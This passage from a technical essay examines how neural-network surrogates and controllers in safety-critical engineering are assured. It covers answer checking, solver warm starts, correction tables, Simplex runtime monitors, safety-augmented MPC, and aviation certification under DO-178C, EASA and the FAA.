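Checking each answer can remove most of the speedup that a network provides. The reduced-basis networks make a prediction in about a millisecond, but checking it takes about a second. On a grid of the usual size, Dovelos's solver took 9.5 seconds, so the network alone is thousands of times faster, but the network and the check together are only about nine times faster. FEniCSx took only 3.8 seconds for both fields, which reduces the speedup to between three and four times.

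Checking an answer instead of solving the problem saves more time as the problem grows. On a grid with 6.3 million values, solving took 333 seconds and checking took 13. The saving disappears if the network predicts only the voltage, because another program then has to find a matching current, which takes about as long as solving the original problem. For power schedules, checking takes almost no time, since the lower bound needs little more than a few multiplications and additions. So whether checking is fast enough to be practical depends more on the problem than on the network.

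A bound doesn't always have to be narrow. If a device is safe with any impedance below 120 ohms, an interval from 75 to 100 ohms is enough to show that it is safe. If the limit is 95 ohms, the same interval leaves open whether the impedance is above or below it, so the system has to use its fallback even if the network's answer was right.

The most serious objection is that many problems have no such bounds. When an equation strongly amplifies small disturbances, as in turbulent flow, the factor that turns a residual into an error bound can grow so quickly that the bound soon becomes useless. A distilled network has no equations to check, and running its teacher for every answer would defeat the purpose of distilling it. Checking answers against a stored table is also pointless, since the system could use the table instead.

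Answers that replace human judgement are even harder to check. McConnell and colleagues point out that when only a few answers are possible, a program can't check an answer given without supporting evidence much faster than it could find the answer. Otherwise, we could try every possible answer and keep the one that passes. A quick and reliable program for checking whether a weld is "good" or "bad" would therefore make the weld network unnecessary. The network could mark a crack as evidence that a weld is bad, and a person could quickly confirm it, but nobody knows what the network could mark to prove that a weld is good.

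## The case for system design: solvers, tables and backups around the network

Checking each answer is useful only if the system can do something else when an answer fails the check. Engineers who favour system design start by designing that fallback. They surround the network with trusted parts so that a wrong output wastes time or memory, or reduces performance, but doesn't cause an accident. The safety argument then depends on the trusted parts, and the network's accuracy determines only whether the network is worth using.

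### Letting a solver finish the job

Many solvers start from a guess u and apply the same update, Ψ, until the answer stops changing. The correct answer u* is a fixed point of the update, meaning that Ψ(u*) = u*. Hsieh, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural PDE Solvers with Convergence Guarantees*, trained a network H to speed up such a solver without moving its fixed point. Leaving out a step that keeps the boundary values fixed, their update is

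u_new = Ψ(u) + H(Ψ(u) − u)

The network, H, takes as input the change that the ordinary update would make. At the correct answer this change is zero, and because H has no biases, its output is also zero. The correct answer therefore remains a fixed point whatever the weights are.

The equation u = 0.9u + 1, whose solution is 10, shows what a bad network can do. The ordinary update removes only 10% of the error at each step. If H multiplies its input by h, each step multiplies the error by 0.9 − 0.1h. With h = 8 this factor is 0.1, and a solver that starts at 0 moves to 9, 9.9 and 9.99. With h = 20 the factor is −1.1, and the solver moves to 21, then −2.1, and keeps getting further from 10 without ever settling on a wrong answer.

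With many unknowns, each step multiplies the error by a matrix, and the solver converges from every starting point if and only if the largest absolute eigenvalue of that matrix is below 1. The matrix doesn't depend on the heat source or the boundary values, so one check covers all of them for a given shape and grid. Hsieh and colleagues trained their larger networks on a 64 × 64 square and tested them on 256 × 256 grids, including an L-shaped region. The solver converged to the correct answer in every setting, typically with a third to a half of the arithmetic the standard method needed. Their approach needs a linear solver to build on.

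A simpler option is to leave the solver unchanged and use the network to supply its starting point. The conjugate gradient method solves large systems Au = b, where A is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, and converges from any starting point. In *NOWS*, Eshaghi, Anitescu and colleagues (2025) used networks to start this solver and reduced its running time by 25–90%, counting the time to run the network but not to train it. In a simulation of rising smoke, the time fell from 295 to 94 seconds, even though they had trained the network on a grid with a sixteenth as many cells. The largest saving was on elastic plates with random holes, where the solver ran about ten times faster than when it started from zero.

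The saving depends on how accurate the final answer has to be. If every iteration shrinks the error by the same factor, a guess correct to two digits saves half the work of a four-digit answer but only a quarter of the work of an eight-digit one. Eshaghi and colleagues found that the saving shrank somewhat at stricter tolerances. They left a systematic test with multigrid methods, which large production codes often use, for later work. McGreivy and Hakim's review of weak baselines is a reason to wait for that test before expecting similar savings in such codes.

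A network can also supply a preconditioner, an approximation M to the inverse of A that takes little compute to apply. The solver then works on MAu = Mb, which has the same solution as long as M is invertible. For conjugate gradients, M must also be symmetric with positive eigenvalues. A builder can guarantee these properties by having the network produce a matrix G and setting M to GGᵀ plus a small positive multiple of the identity matrix. In *Learning Sparse Approximate Inverse Preconditioners for Conjugate Gradient Solvers on GPUs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) cut solution times by 40–53% with a learned preconditioner.

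The gain is less consistent against strong baselines. In *BandPC*, Li, Yang and Qiu (2026) trained a network to choose a sequence of preconditioners and switch between them as the residual falls. Compared with the best traditional preconditioner for each matrix, the network gave the shortest solution time on 33.1% of the test matrices. The comparison is demanding because an engineer with a new matrix doesn't know in advance which traditional preconditioner will be best.

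The same reasoning applies to searches. A network verifier that splits neurons into cases has to settle every case before it can report a proof. If another network chooses which neuron to split first, a poor choice slows the proof but can't make it invalid.

### When a good guess makes the solver fail

A warm start preserves whatever guarantee the solver already had, which can be weak for nonlinear equations. *WINO* (2026) uses a network to start a solver for stretched elastic materials and claims to keep the convergence guarantees of traditional solvers. Its solver uses Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with a linear approximation at the current guess. The basic form of this method is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close enough to the solution.

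In *Spectrally Safe Neural Operator Warm-Starts for Large-Scale Newton Solvers*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that a low average error doesn't ensure a good starting point for Newton's method. They trained a network to predict how a nearly incompressible sheet deforms when stretched, with an average error of about 0.3%. They then started Newton's method from its predictions at seven loads, with three ways of solving the linear equations inside each step.

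| Linear solver | Loads solved, original network | Loads solved, after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Flexible GMRES (an iterative solver with weaker requirements) | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Direct factorization | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Newton's method solved all seven without the network, so the network's guess was often worse than no guess. Without the guess, though, the method took 107 to 211 steps, while the successful warm starts mostly took fewer than ten.

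The trouble came from small areas of the sheet that the network compressed too much. At one load, it predicted that some spots would shrink to about 40% of their original size, while no spot in the true solution shrinks below about 80%. These spots were hard to see in a picture and barely affected the average error, but they gave the matrix of the linear equations nine negative eigenvalues. Conjugate gradients requires all eigenvalues to be positive. The extra training penalized such changes in volume and needed no new solver runs. On a three-dimensional problem with 6.4 million unknowns, the repaired method was up to 5.4 times faster than the usual approach of raising the load in small steps.

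Oh and colleagues also tested a method that applies the network at every step instead of only at the start. On a small problem with a slightly undertrained network, Newton's method repeatedly brought the residual down to about 10⁻⁸, and the network then raised it back above 10⁻⁴. Hsieh's correction vanishes at the solution by design, but this network's doesn't, so each application reintroduced the network's error.

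The solver detects all these failures because the residual never falls below the tolerance. The system can then restart from an ordinary guess, so the bad prediction only wastes time. The solver would fail to detect only a switch to a different valid solution.

### A table of corrections

If the reference is a table, engineers can store the entries that the network gets wrong and use them to correct it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this at the German Aerospace Center for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. They built each Safety Net as follows:

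1. Train the networks on every grid point in the table to predict the best advisory. Memorizing the data is the aim here, since the table contains every input that the system will use.
2. Run the finished networks at every grid point.
3. Wherever a network disagrees with the table, store the point and the correct advisory in a correction table.
4. In flight, round the encounter to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the correction table, use the stored advisory, and otherwise run the network.

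The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, however bad the networks are, because a worse network only makes the correction table longer. Showing this requires no statistics or network verifier. Each advisory takes less than 0.05 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and the system needs one per second.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
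| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, which makes HCAS about 860 times smaller and VCAS 18 times smaller. But the 4 GiB system covers many more situations and stores a score for every advisory, while the Safety Nets store only the best advisory on a much smaller grid. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison, though it is calculated from the number of grid points and isn't one of their results. A plain list of the best advisories would take less memory than either Safety Net.

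A correction takes more memory than an ordinary table entry because it also records where it applies. In the current VCAS software, each correction takes about 280 bytes, so the corrections are smaller than a plain table only if the networks are wrong at fewer than one point in 280, but they are wrong at about one in 45. Christensen and colleagues propose a compact 17-byte format, which they estimate would reduce the VCAS total to 20 MiB, slightly less than the plain table.

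The method might be more useful at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the complete ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each combination that HCAS assigns to one network, so even one byte per point would take more than a gigabyte. They stress that their sizes don't predict those of a production system, and nobody knows how often small networks would be wrong on such a grid. The method is impossible for a reference with many inputs. The Airbus stress networks have 216 loads, and a grid with just two values for each load would have about 10^65 points.

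The guarantee also doesn't cover how well rounding works between grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original table-based systems interpolate the scores there instead. An earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues covered whole regions. It divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes, applied network verification to each, and stored the table's entries for every box where the proof failed. Its networks took up at least 122 MB, and it covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of speeds.

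### A monitor and a backup controller

A controller for a drone or a chemical reactor usually has no table to fall back on. Engineers can instead use the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance that combines a high-performance controller not proven safe, a simple backup controller proven safe, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the architecture to a method for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while the system runs. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes how Phan and colleagues later used a neural network as the high-performance controller.

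The backup doesn't have to do the network's job. For example, a network might fly a delivery drone through a city, while its backup can only hover and land. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this kind of difference fundamental to Simplex.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its backup brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor acts every 0.1 seconds and the network could accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the vehicle may travel another 2 metres and then need 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch 42.8 metres from the wall. With a delay of one second, it would have to switch at 69.4 metres, and the network could be used in many fewer situations.

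Few systems have such a simple formula. Some monitors calculate all the states the system could reach in the near future, and finish before the next decision. The switching rule depends so much on the system that engineers have to design it anew for each use.

### What a rejected answer costs

If the original solver serves as the backup, it is easy to calculate what the network saves. Suppose the solver takes 100 ms, the network 1 ms and the check 5 ms, and the check rejects 10% of the answers. Every case needs the network and the check, and one case in ten also needs the solver, so

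mean time = 1 + 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 16 ms

worst case = 1 + 5 + 100 = 106 ms

For a large batch of calculations, such as thousands of power schedules, only the mean time matters, and this system is about six times faster than the solver. A better network could reduce the mean to no less than 6 ms, most of it for the check, even if none of its answers were rejected. The system would still save some time with a much worse network, as long as the check rejected fewer than 94% of the network's answers.

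A controller that has to act every 50 ms would miss its deadline on one step in ten. The misses would probably come in groups, since the conditions that cause one rejection often last several steps. They would also tend to come in unusual situations, when a late response may do the most harm. Starting the solver at the same time as the network would reduce the worst case to 100 ms, which is still too slow, and the solver would then run on every step. A system with a hard deadline therefore needs a backup that is fast as well as safe.

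### A backup plan that is always ready

Model predictive control (MPC) can provide such a backup. An MPC controller uses a model of the system to plan its next inputs, for example the next ten. It searches for the plan that minimizes an objective function while keeping the system within its limits. It applies only the first input, then measures the new state and plans again. Solving an optimization problem for each plan may take too long, so engineers train networks to imitate the solver.

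Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, did this for simulations of a chemical reactor and a quadcopter. The quadcopter needs a new input every 100 ms, but the solver took 1,592 ms. They rejected using the network's output as a warm start for the solver, because the solver's worst-case time would still be long. They also cited experiments in which warm starts from a network increased the average time.

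Their network predicts the whole plan instead of only the next input, so a program can check it. At each step the controller does the following:

1. Simulate the network's plan from the measured state.
2. Confirm that every input and state is within its limits, and that the plan ends in the terminal set, a region where a known simple controller can keep the system indefinitely.
3. If the plan passes, compare its cost with that of the backup plan and keep the cheaper one. If it fails, keep the backup plan.
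4. Apply the first input of the chosen plan. The remaining inputs, followed by one from the simple controller, become the backup plan for the next step.

The new backup plan is safe without another check. Suppose the chosen plan takes the quadcopter through states A, B and C, and C is in the terminal set. After the first input, the quadcopter is at A. The backup plan takes it through B and C, which have already passed the check, and then the simple controller keeps it in the terminal set for one more step. The same argument applies at every later step. Even if every later plan from the network failed the check, the quadcopter would follow its last safe plan into the terminal set and stay there.

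The cost comparison also ensures that the system makes progress. Each backup plan has a lower cost than the plan it came from until the system reaches its target, and the controller never chooses a plan with a higher cost than the backup. The system therefore approaches its target no matter how often the controller rejects the network's output.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the solver | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |
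| Time for the network and the check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Safe simulations, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe simulations, with the check and backup plan | 100% | 100% |
| How often the controller used the backup plan | 48.8% | 8.16% |

The controller takes the same time whether it accepts or rejects the network's plan, because the backup plan is already in memory. Hose and colleagues acknowledge that the solver was slow partly because they didn't give it a warm start, but even a single iteration took 2.4 ms for the quadcopter. A high rejection rate need not mean that the network is dangerous. For the reactor, almost all rejections happened because the backup plan scored better on the controller's objective. For the quadcopter, though, 72.5% of the rejected plans would have broken a limit, such as the position of a wall.

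The proof assumes that the system starts with a safe plan and that the model is exact. If a gust pushes a real quadcopter into a state outside the plan, the earlier check no longer covers that state. Engineers can allow for disturbances up to a known size by planning with stricter limits, which makes the controller more cautious. Hose and colleagues leave the handling of model errors to future work.

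### What can still go wrong

Suppose a network produces a dangerous output for one in every 1,000 inputs, and its monitor misses one in 100 of these. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous output gets through once in 100,000 inputs. A few thousand tests could support each of the two rates, while testing the combined rate directly would take about 300,000. But if the network and the monitor rely on the same camera, fog may make both fail at once, and the combined rate could be close to one in 1,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant copies remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends parts that use different algorithms or sensors.

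A monitor also catches only the dangers its designers defined. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most vehicle monitors check for local problems, such as a collision or leaving the road. A vehicle can pass all these checks and still reach a point where it cannot complete its route within its remaining budget. Monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs also make errors.

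Switching can do harm even when both controllers are safe. In the braking example, if the monitor handed control back as soon as the vehicle was just outside the switching distance, the network might accelerate again, and the vehicle would alternate between braking and accelerating. In some systems, switching between two stable controllers at the wrong moments makes the system unstable. Designers can require a larger margin before the network takes over again, or a minimum time between switches. In a simulation, a fallback may not stop small errors from building up, as in Thümmler and Kuroda's collapsing star.

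The hardest objection to answer is that some functions have no safe fallback. An aircraft in flight can't stop as a car often can, and if its collision-avoidance system gives no advisory, the effect is the same as advising the pilot to continue. Interactions between systems make the problem harder. Two drones may each have a backup that is safe on its own, yet still collide if both turn the same way to avoid each other. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* describes a version of Simplex for groups of vehicles, and notes that its designers have to reason about these interactions as well as each decision.

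A human inspector could be the fallback for the weld network, and the teacher could be the fallback for a distilled network. Both are trusted and available, though using them takes extra resources. Neither network has a reliable monitor, because its answers are hard to check. The factory can send the inspector every weld whose score is close to the limit, but a cracked weld that the network passes with a score far from the limit will never reach the inspector.

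## The case for assuring development, and what regulators accept

The weld network has no reliable monitor, but a buyer can still ask how its maker collected the pictures, who labelled them and what happened when inspectors disagreed. Engineers who favour development assurance want an authority to ask such questions about every learned component whose failure could do harm, including those with good tests or proofs.

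Supporters of development assurance argue that the other kinds of evidence all depend on how people worked. A statistical bound holds only if nobody changed the network after seeing the test results. A proof applies to the weights in one file, and someone has to make sure that the same file is installed on the aircraft. A checker confirms only what its specification covers. Nobody can verify these conditions by examining the network alone. For example, only the development records show whether the builder deleted the solver runs that crashed.

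Civil aviation adopted this approach for ordinary software, partly because nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate extreme reliability. Safety engineers judge how much harm a component's failure could do and assign the component an assurance level from A to D. The software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, covering planning, requirements, coding, testing and record-keeping.

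### Why the software rules fit networks badly

Suppose an ordinary program must add 15% to the landing distance if the runway is wet. The requirement is one sentence, and a programmer writes a line or two of code for it. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the code. The reviewer can also trace code back to requirements, to find any code that has none and may do something nobody asked for. If every test uses a dry runway, a coverage measurement will show that the wet-runway code never ran.

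Neither check works on a network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. For example, a network that computes braking distance multiplies its inputs by the same weights whether the runway is wet or dry, so one dry-runway test covers all the code without showing whether the network is correct for wet runways. Counting each ReLU's active and inactive states separately would help only a little, because a modest set of tests can put most neurons in both states while trying almost none of the possible combinations of states.

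Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, called the traceability objectives irrelevant to neural networks because no layer, neuron or weight represents a design choice made to meet a requirement. The code that runs the network traces only to requirements such as "multiply these numbers and add them up", so engineers have no obvious way to show that training introduced no unwanted behaviour.

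How much this matters depends on the assurance level, because DO-178C requires less coverage at lower levels.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required of ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and branch, plus evidence that each condition can change the decision it belongs to |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and branch |
| C | Major | Every statement |
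| D | Minor | None |

At level D, the standard also doesn't require developers to trace source code to detailed requirements. A network at a low assurance level may therefore fit the existing rules with some adaptation. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a conference talk, presents a custom workflow that it claims can meet every objective of the existing standards at levels C and D. Most of the industry, however, has concluded that something new is needed. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a report by a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the gaps in existing standards. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee found that traditional development assurance isn't sufficient on its own.

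### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. It covers all the planned and systematic actions taken to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on unseen inputs and tolerate small disturbances.

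Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. They go down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of single parts to tests of the whole system. The W-shaped process adds another V for the learning. For the braking-distance network, it would go roughly as follows:

1. System engineers state what the network has to predict, how accurately, and in which conditions. These conditions, such as the ranges of aircraft weight, speed and runway state, form its operational design domain.
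2. Data engineers write requirements for the data, collect and prepare examples, and divide them into sets for training, tuning and testing. They check that the examples are correct and represent the whole domain.
3. Developers choose a network design, train it, and record which data, settings and software produced each version.
4. They verify the trained network on independent data. They also measure its response to disturbances and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs.
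5. Programmers turn the network into software for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.
6. Engineers test this software on the computer, and then test the complete system against the requirements from step 1.

Steps 2 to 4 are the added V, and the network's weights stay fixed after that. EASA's guidance sets objectives for the steps. One is to provide a quantifiable bound on how the network generalizes, which statistical testing methods can sometimes supply. Another is to qualify the training software, meaning to show that it is fit for its purpose, but this applies only if developers want credit for the training process itself. EASA prefers them to rely on that software as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed network. A bug in the training software is then tolerable if verification would reveal its effects.

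EASA also expects an explanation of the network's outputs, with enough detail for developers and auditors to investigate a fault and enough for a pilot to decide whether to follow the advice. If nobody can fully explain the network's internal logic, which is likely with 76,641 weights, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

A surrogate makes some of these steps easier, because its builder can run the solver wherever the data are sparse. But the builder also has to record the solver's version, mesh and settings as carefully as the data, because the correct answers in the training data depend on them. If the solver's developers later fix a bug, someone has to know which networks were trained on results from the faulty version.

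The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried out the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company, and described the work in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021). The network finds runways in camera images. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the flight tests went well, and the system identified runways that were absent from its training data as well as familiar ones. But a single project can't show how much the process contributed, because a network built less carefully might have passed the same tests.

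This weakness affects development assurance in general. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate. Software developed this way has rarely caused accidents in decades of flying, and supporters can cite that record. But the record comes from ordinary code, which reviewers can read, and learned components do not yet have a comparable one.

### The cruise-level network

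An airliner's most efficient cruising altitude depends on conditions such as its weight and the wind. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilot. The algorithm that computes this altitude needs a lot of computing resources, so Collins trained a compact neural network to replace it.

The company chose this function because its errors can do little harm. A poor suggestion may waste fuel, but the pilot decides whether to follow it. The function is therefore at level D, and Collins and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without exposing anyone to much risk. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a report on a conference panel, says Kyle Ford of Collins explained that the function wasn't a new capability and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself".

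The FAA had no general rule for networks, so the two sides used its issue paper process. An issue paper records how an applicant will resolve a question that the existing rules don't settle. Collins started with a white paper that contained:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings
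- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and did what the advisory function needed.

After working with Collins for more than a year, the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance with its airworthiness rules. The approved issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The network had to meet the full requirements of its level, even though it was a small part of a larger program.

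The FAA has thus accepted that a network can replace a trusted algorithm, which was not certain beforehand. Agreeing on a means of compliance does not approve a product, though, and neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans mentions an aircraft flying with the network. They also don't give the network's size, its error or the number of tests, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the evidence was. Both accounts rely on Collins employees, although the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning also used an altitude recommender as an example in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025).

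The case was also favourable. The original algorithm still exists, so Collins could calculate the correct answer for any test input. The software standard requires no coverage measurement at level D, so the agreement did not have to settle what should replace that measurement. Developers of a braking-distance network would have to answer that question and meet much stricter accuracy requirements if an underestimate could send an aircraft off the runway.

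### Should authorities judge the process or the network?

SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for learned components, built around the W-shaped process. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Officials from both regulators take part in the committee, but the FAA objects that the draft emphasizes how developers work more than how the finished network behaves. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that an applicant should turn into requirements for each system and then support with evidence. The right-hand column of this table lists possible evidence from the methods described earlier and does not come from the FAA.

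| Characteristic | The FAA's meaning | Possible evidence for a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Errors on the solver runs used to build it |
| Behaviour | The output inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Proofs over the domain, and a monitor for inputs outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in predictions | Errors on fresh, random solver runs |
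| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | Conformal intervals |
| Sensitivity | The change in the output when an input is disturbed | A proven limit, such as the 5% stability rule |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | A comparison of the training inputs with the domain |

Auditors have good reason to want evidence about the network itself. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts can have nearly identical development records, yet one may have a much larger worst error, and an auditor can't tell which from the records alone. Testing, proof and error bounds can all reveal such a difference, and the FAA's list allows each of them.

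But measurements of a network are limited by the data behind them. If neither the training set nor the test set contains a heavy aircraft on an icy runway, the expected error may be tiny and still give no information about that landing. This is why the FAA's list includes data completeness, and establishing it means asking how people chose the data. The committee also disputes that it neglects performance. Its presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describes the approach as performance-based, with system requirements that guide the performance, the data quality and the process. Developers must still do the usual analysis of what happens if the function fails, and must meet more objectives when the consequences are worse.

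Part of the disagreement is over what "learning assurance" means. In Pham's scheme, the developers of the training software are responsible for learning assurance, the developers of the network for its behaviour, the programmers for the final software, and the applicant for the safety of the aircraft. Learning assurance in this sense can't justify relying on a network. EASA's definition is much wider and includes the performance of the finished component. The practical difference is smaller than it appears, but a manufacturer that sells in both markets may still have to prepare two sets of evidence, which Bezzecchi and colleagues fear would make many projects too expensive.

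Both approaches depend on describing the operational design domain accurately. Liu, who works at Collins, notes in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that engineers commonly treat every combination of values within the training data's input ranges as possible. Altitude might range from 0 to 12 km and air temperature from −60 to 40 °C, but the air at 12 km is never 40 °C, so a violation found there is irrelevant to certification. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the training inputs instead, which is the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between them. Current network verifiers can handle such a region directly.

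The hull excludes many impossible combinations, but it also excludes any real condition beyond the training data. A proof over the hull doesn't apply to such conditions, so the applicant still has to show, as in step 2 of the W-shaped process, that the data cover every condition the aircraft will meet.

AIA, the trade association of the US aerospace industry, wants regulators to evaluate a learned component by its role in the system instead of regulating the model. It also argues that such a component shouldn't face higher safety requirements than a conventional one with the same risk. The case for equal safety requirements is strong, but a network may need more evidence than conventional code to give the same confidence, because a reviewer can't read its weights the way they can read code.

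### The position in late 2026

Nobody has yet published a final aviation standard for learned components. The main European and international documents are still drafts or proposals.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Components that learn from labelled examples before deployment, at levels C and D only | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
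| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |

The joint standard is running late. Its first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE still aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the end of 2026. It also lists supporting documents, including one on use cases, for mid-2027. The delay matters in Europe because EASA wants the standard to support its own rules.

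Neither the standard nor EASA's initial policy allows learned components at levels A and B. The committee couldn't agree on guidance for them, and EASA considers the operating experience too limited and the methods too immature. This keeps networks out of the functions whose failure could most easily destroy an aircraft, however strong a particular network's proof or safeguards are. It also rules out networks that keep learning in flight.

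NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposal for binding requirements on AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and that a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. Proposed Issue 03 is guidance, and EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper under its current plan. "Level 3" in Issue 03 refers to advanced automation, with the human user at a distance or absent, and is not an assurance level. The cruise-level network would presumably be at Level 1 on this scale, since it only assists the pilot, and at assurance level D.

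Until these documents are final, European applicants agree on individual conditions with EASA, much as Collins did with the FAA. The FAA prefers to work this way for now. Under its 2024 roadmap, the agency starts with low-risk uses, relies on existing rules wherever they are adequate, and postpones wider standards until it has learned from real projects.

First approvals have been hard to predict. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reports that Daedalean expected PilotEye, which detects objects with a camera and a neural network, to be certified by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's summary of its work for a regulators' conference in September 2026 lists rules, guidance and research but no approved product, though it isn't a register of approvals and may omit one. *Safety Assurance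 for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports research from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### When a surrogate needs no qualification

Engineers use most surrogates on the ground, to design parts, choose tests or plan maintenance, and the rules for these uses may be much lighter. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If safety-related work depends on outputs that have not been verified this way, the tool would need qualification, with stricter requirements where the risk is greater. DO-178C already applies a similar principle to conventional software tools, requiring qualification when a tool replaces or shortens a required step and nobody verifies its output.

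An engineer can use a surrogate to sort through ten thousand wing shapes without including any of its numbers in the safety case, because the trusted solver analyzes the shape that the company will build.

Suppose instead that the engineer has one wing and 100,000 load cases, and uses the surrogate to pick the 50 most severe for the solver. The solver can confirm the stresses in those 50, but the engineer is also assuming that the other 99,950 are less severe, which nobody has checked. A severe case whose stresses the surrogate badly underestimates would never reach the solver. To verify the selection fully, the engineer would have to run all 100,000 cases through the solver, or obtain a proven limit on how far the surrogate can underestimate a stress.

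The Airbus maintenance networks raise the same difficulty more directly. If a maintenance engineer uses the estimated stresses to decide how long a part can stay in service, full verification would mean running the slow simulation for every flight, so the network would save no time. Checking only a sample of flights would not be full verification. The network would probably need qualification, unless each answer came with a certificate that a separate program could check quickly.

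EASA's exemption therefore favours components whose answers are easy to check. Examples are a power schedule with a price that bounds its cost, and a network that only supplies a solver's first guess, since the solver still produces the answer that people rely on. Neither example comes from aviation, but the same reasoning would apply. EASA's paper is also cautiously worded. It offers reference points to other authorities and is not a rule, and an applicant would still have to agree with the regulator on what counts as full and independent.

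### Factories, cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in industrial safety systems, classifies each application on two scales. The first describes how the AI affects safety, from making automatic decisions in a safety function, through use only as a development tool, to having no influence on safety. The second describes whether existing safety standards are adequate for the technology, additional methods could fill the gaps, or no known methods would be enough. An offline surrogate would count as a development tool on the first scale, which is close to EASA's approach. A technical report can't impose requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide them.

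For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, adapts two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken but a function doesn't perform well enough in some situation. Most of a trained network's dangerous errors are of the second kind. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive the network's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage its data through a defined life cycle, build a documented safety argument and keep monitoring after the vehicle is on the road. This resembles the W-shaped process, with more emphasis on what happens after release.

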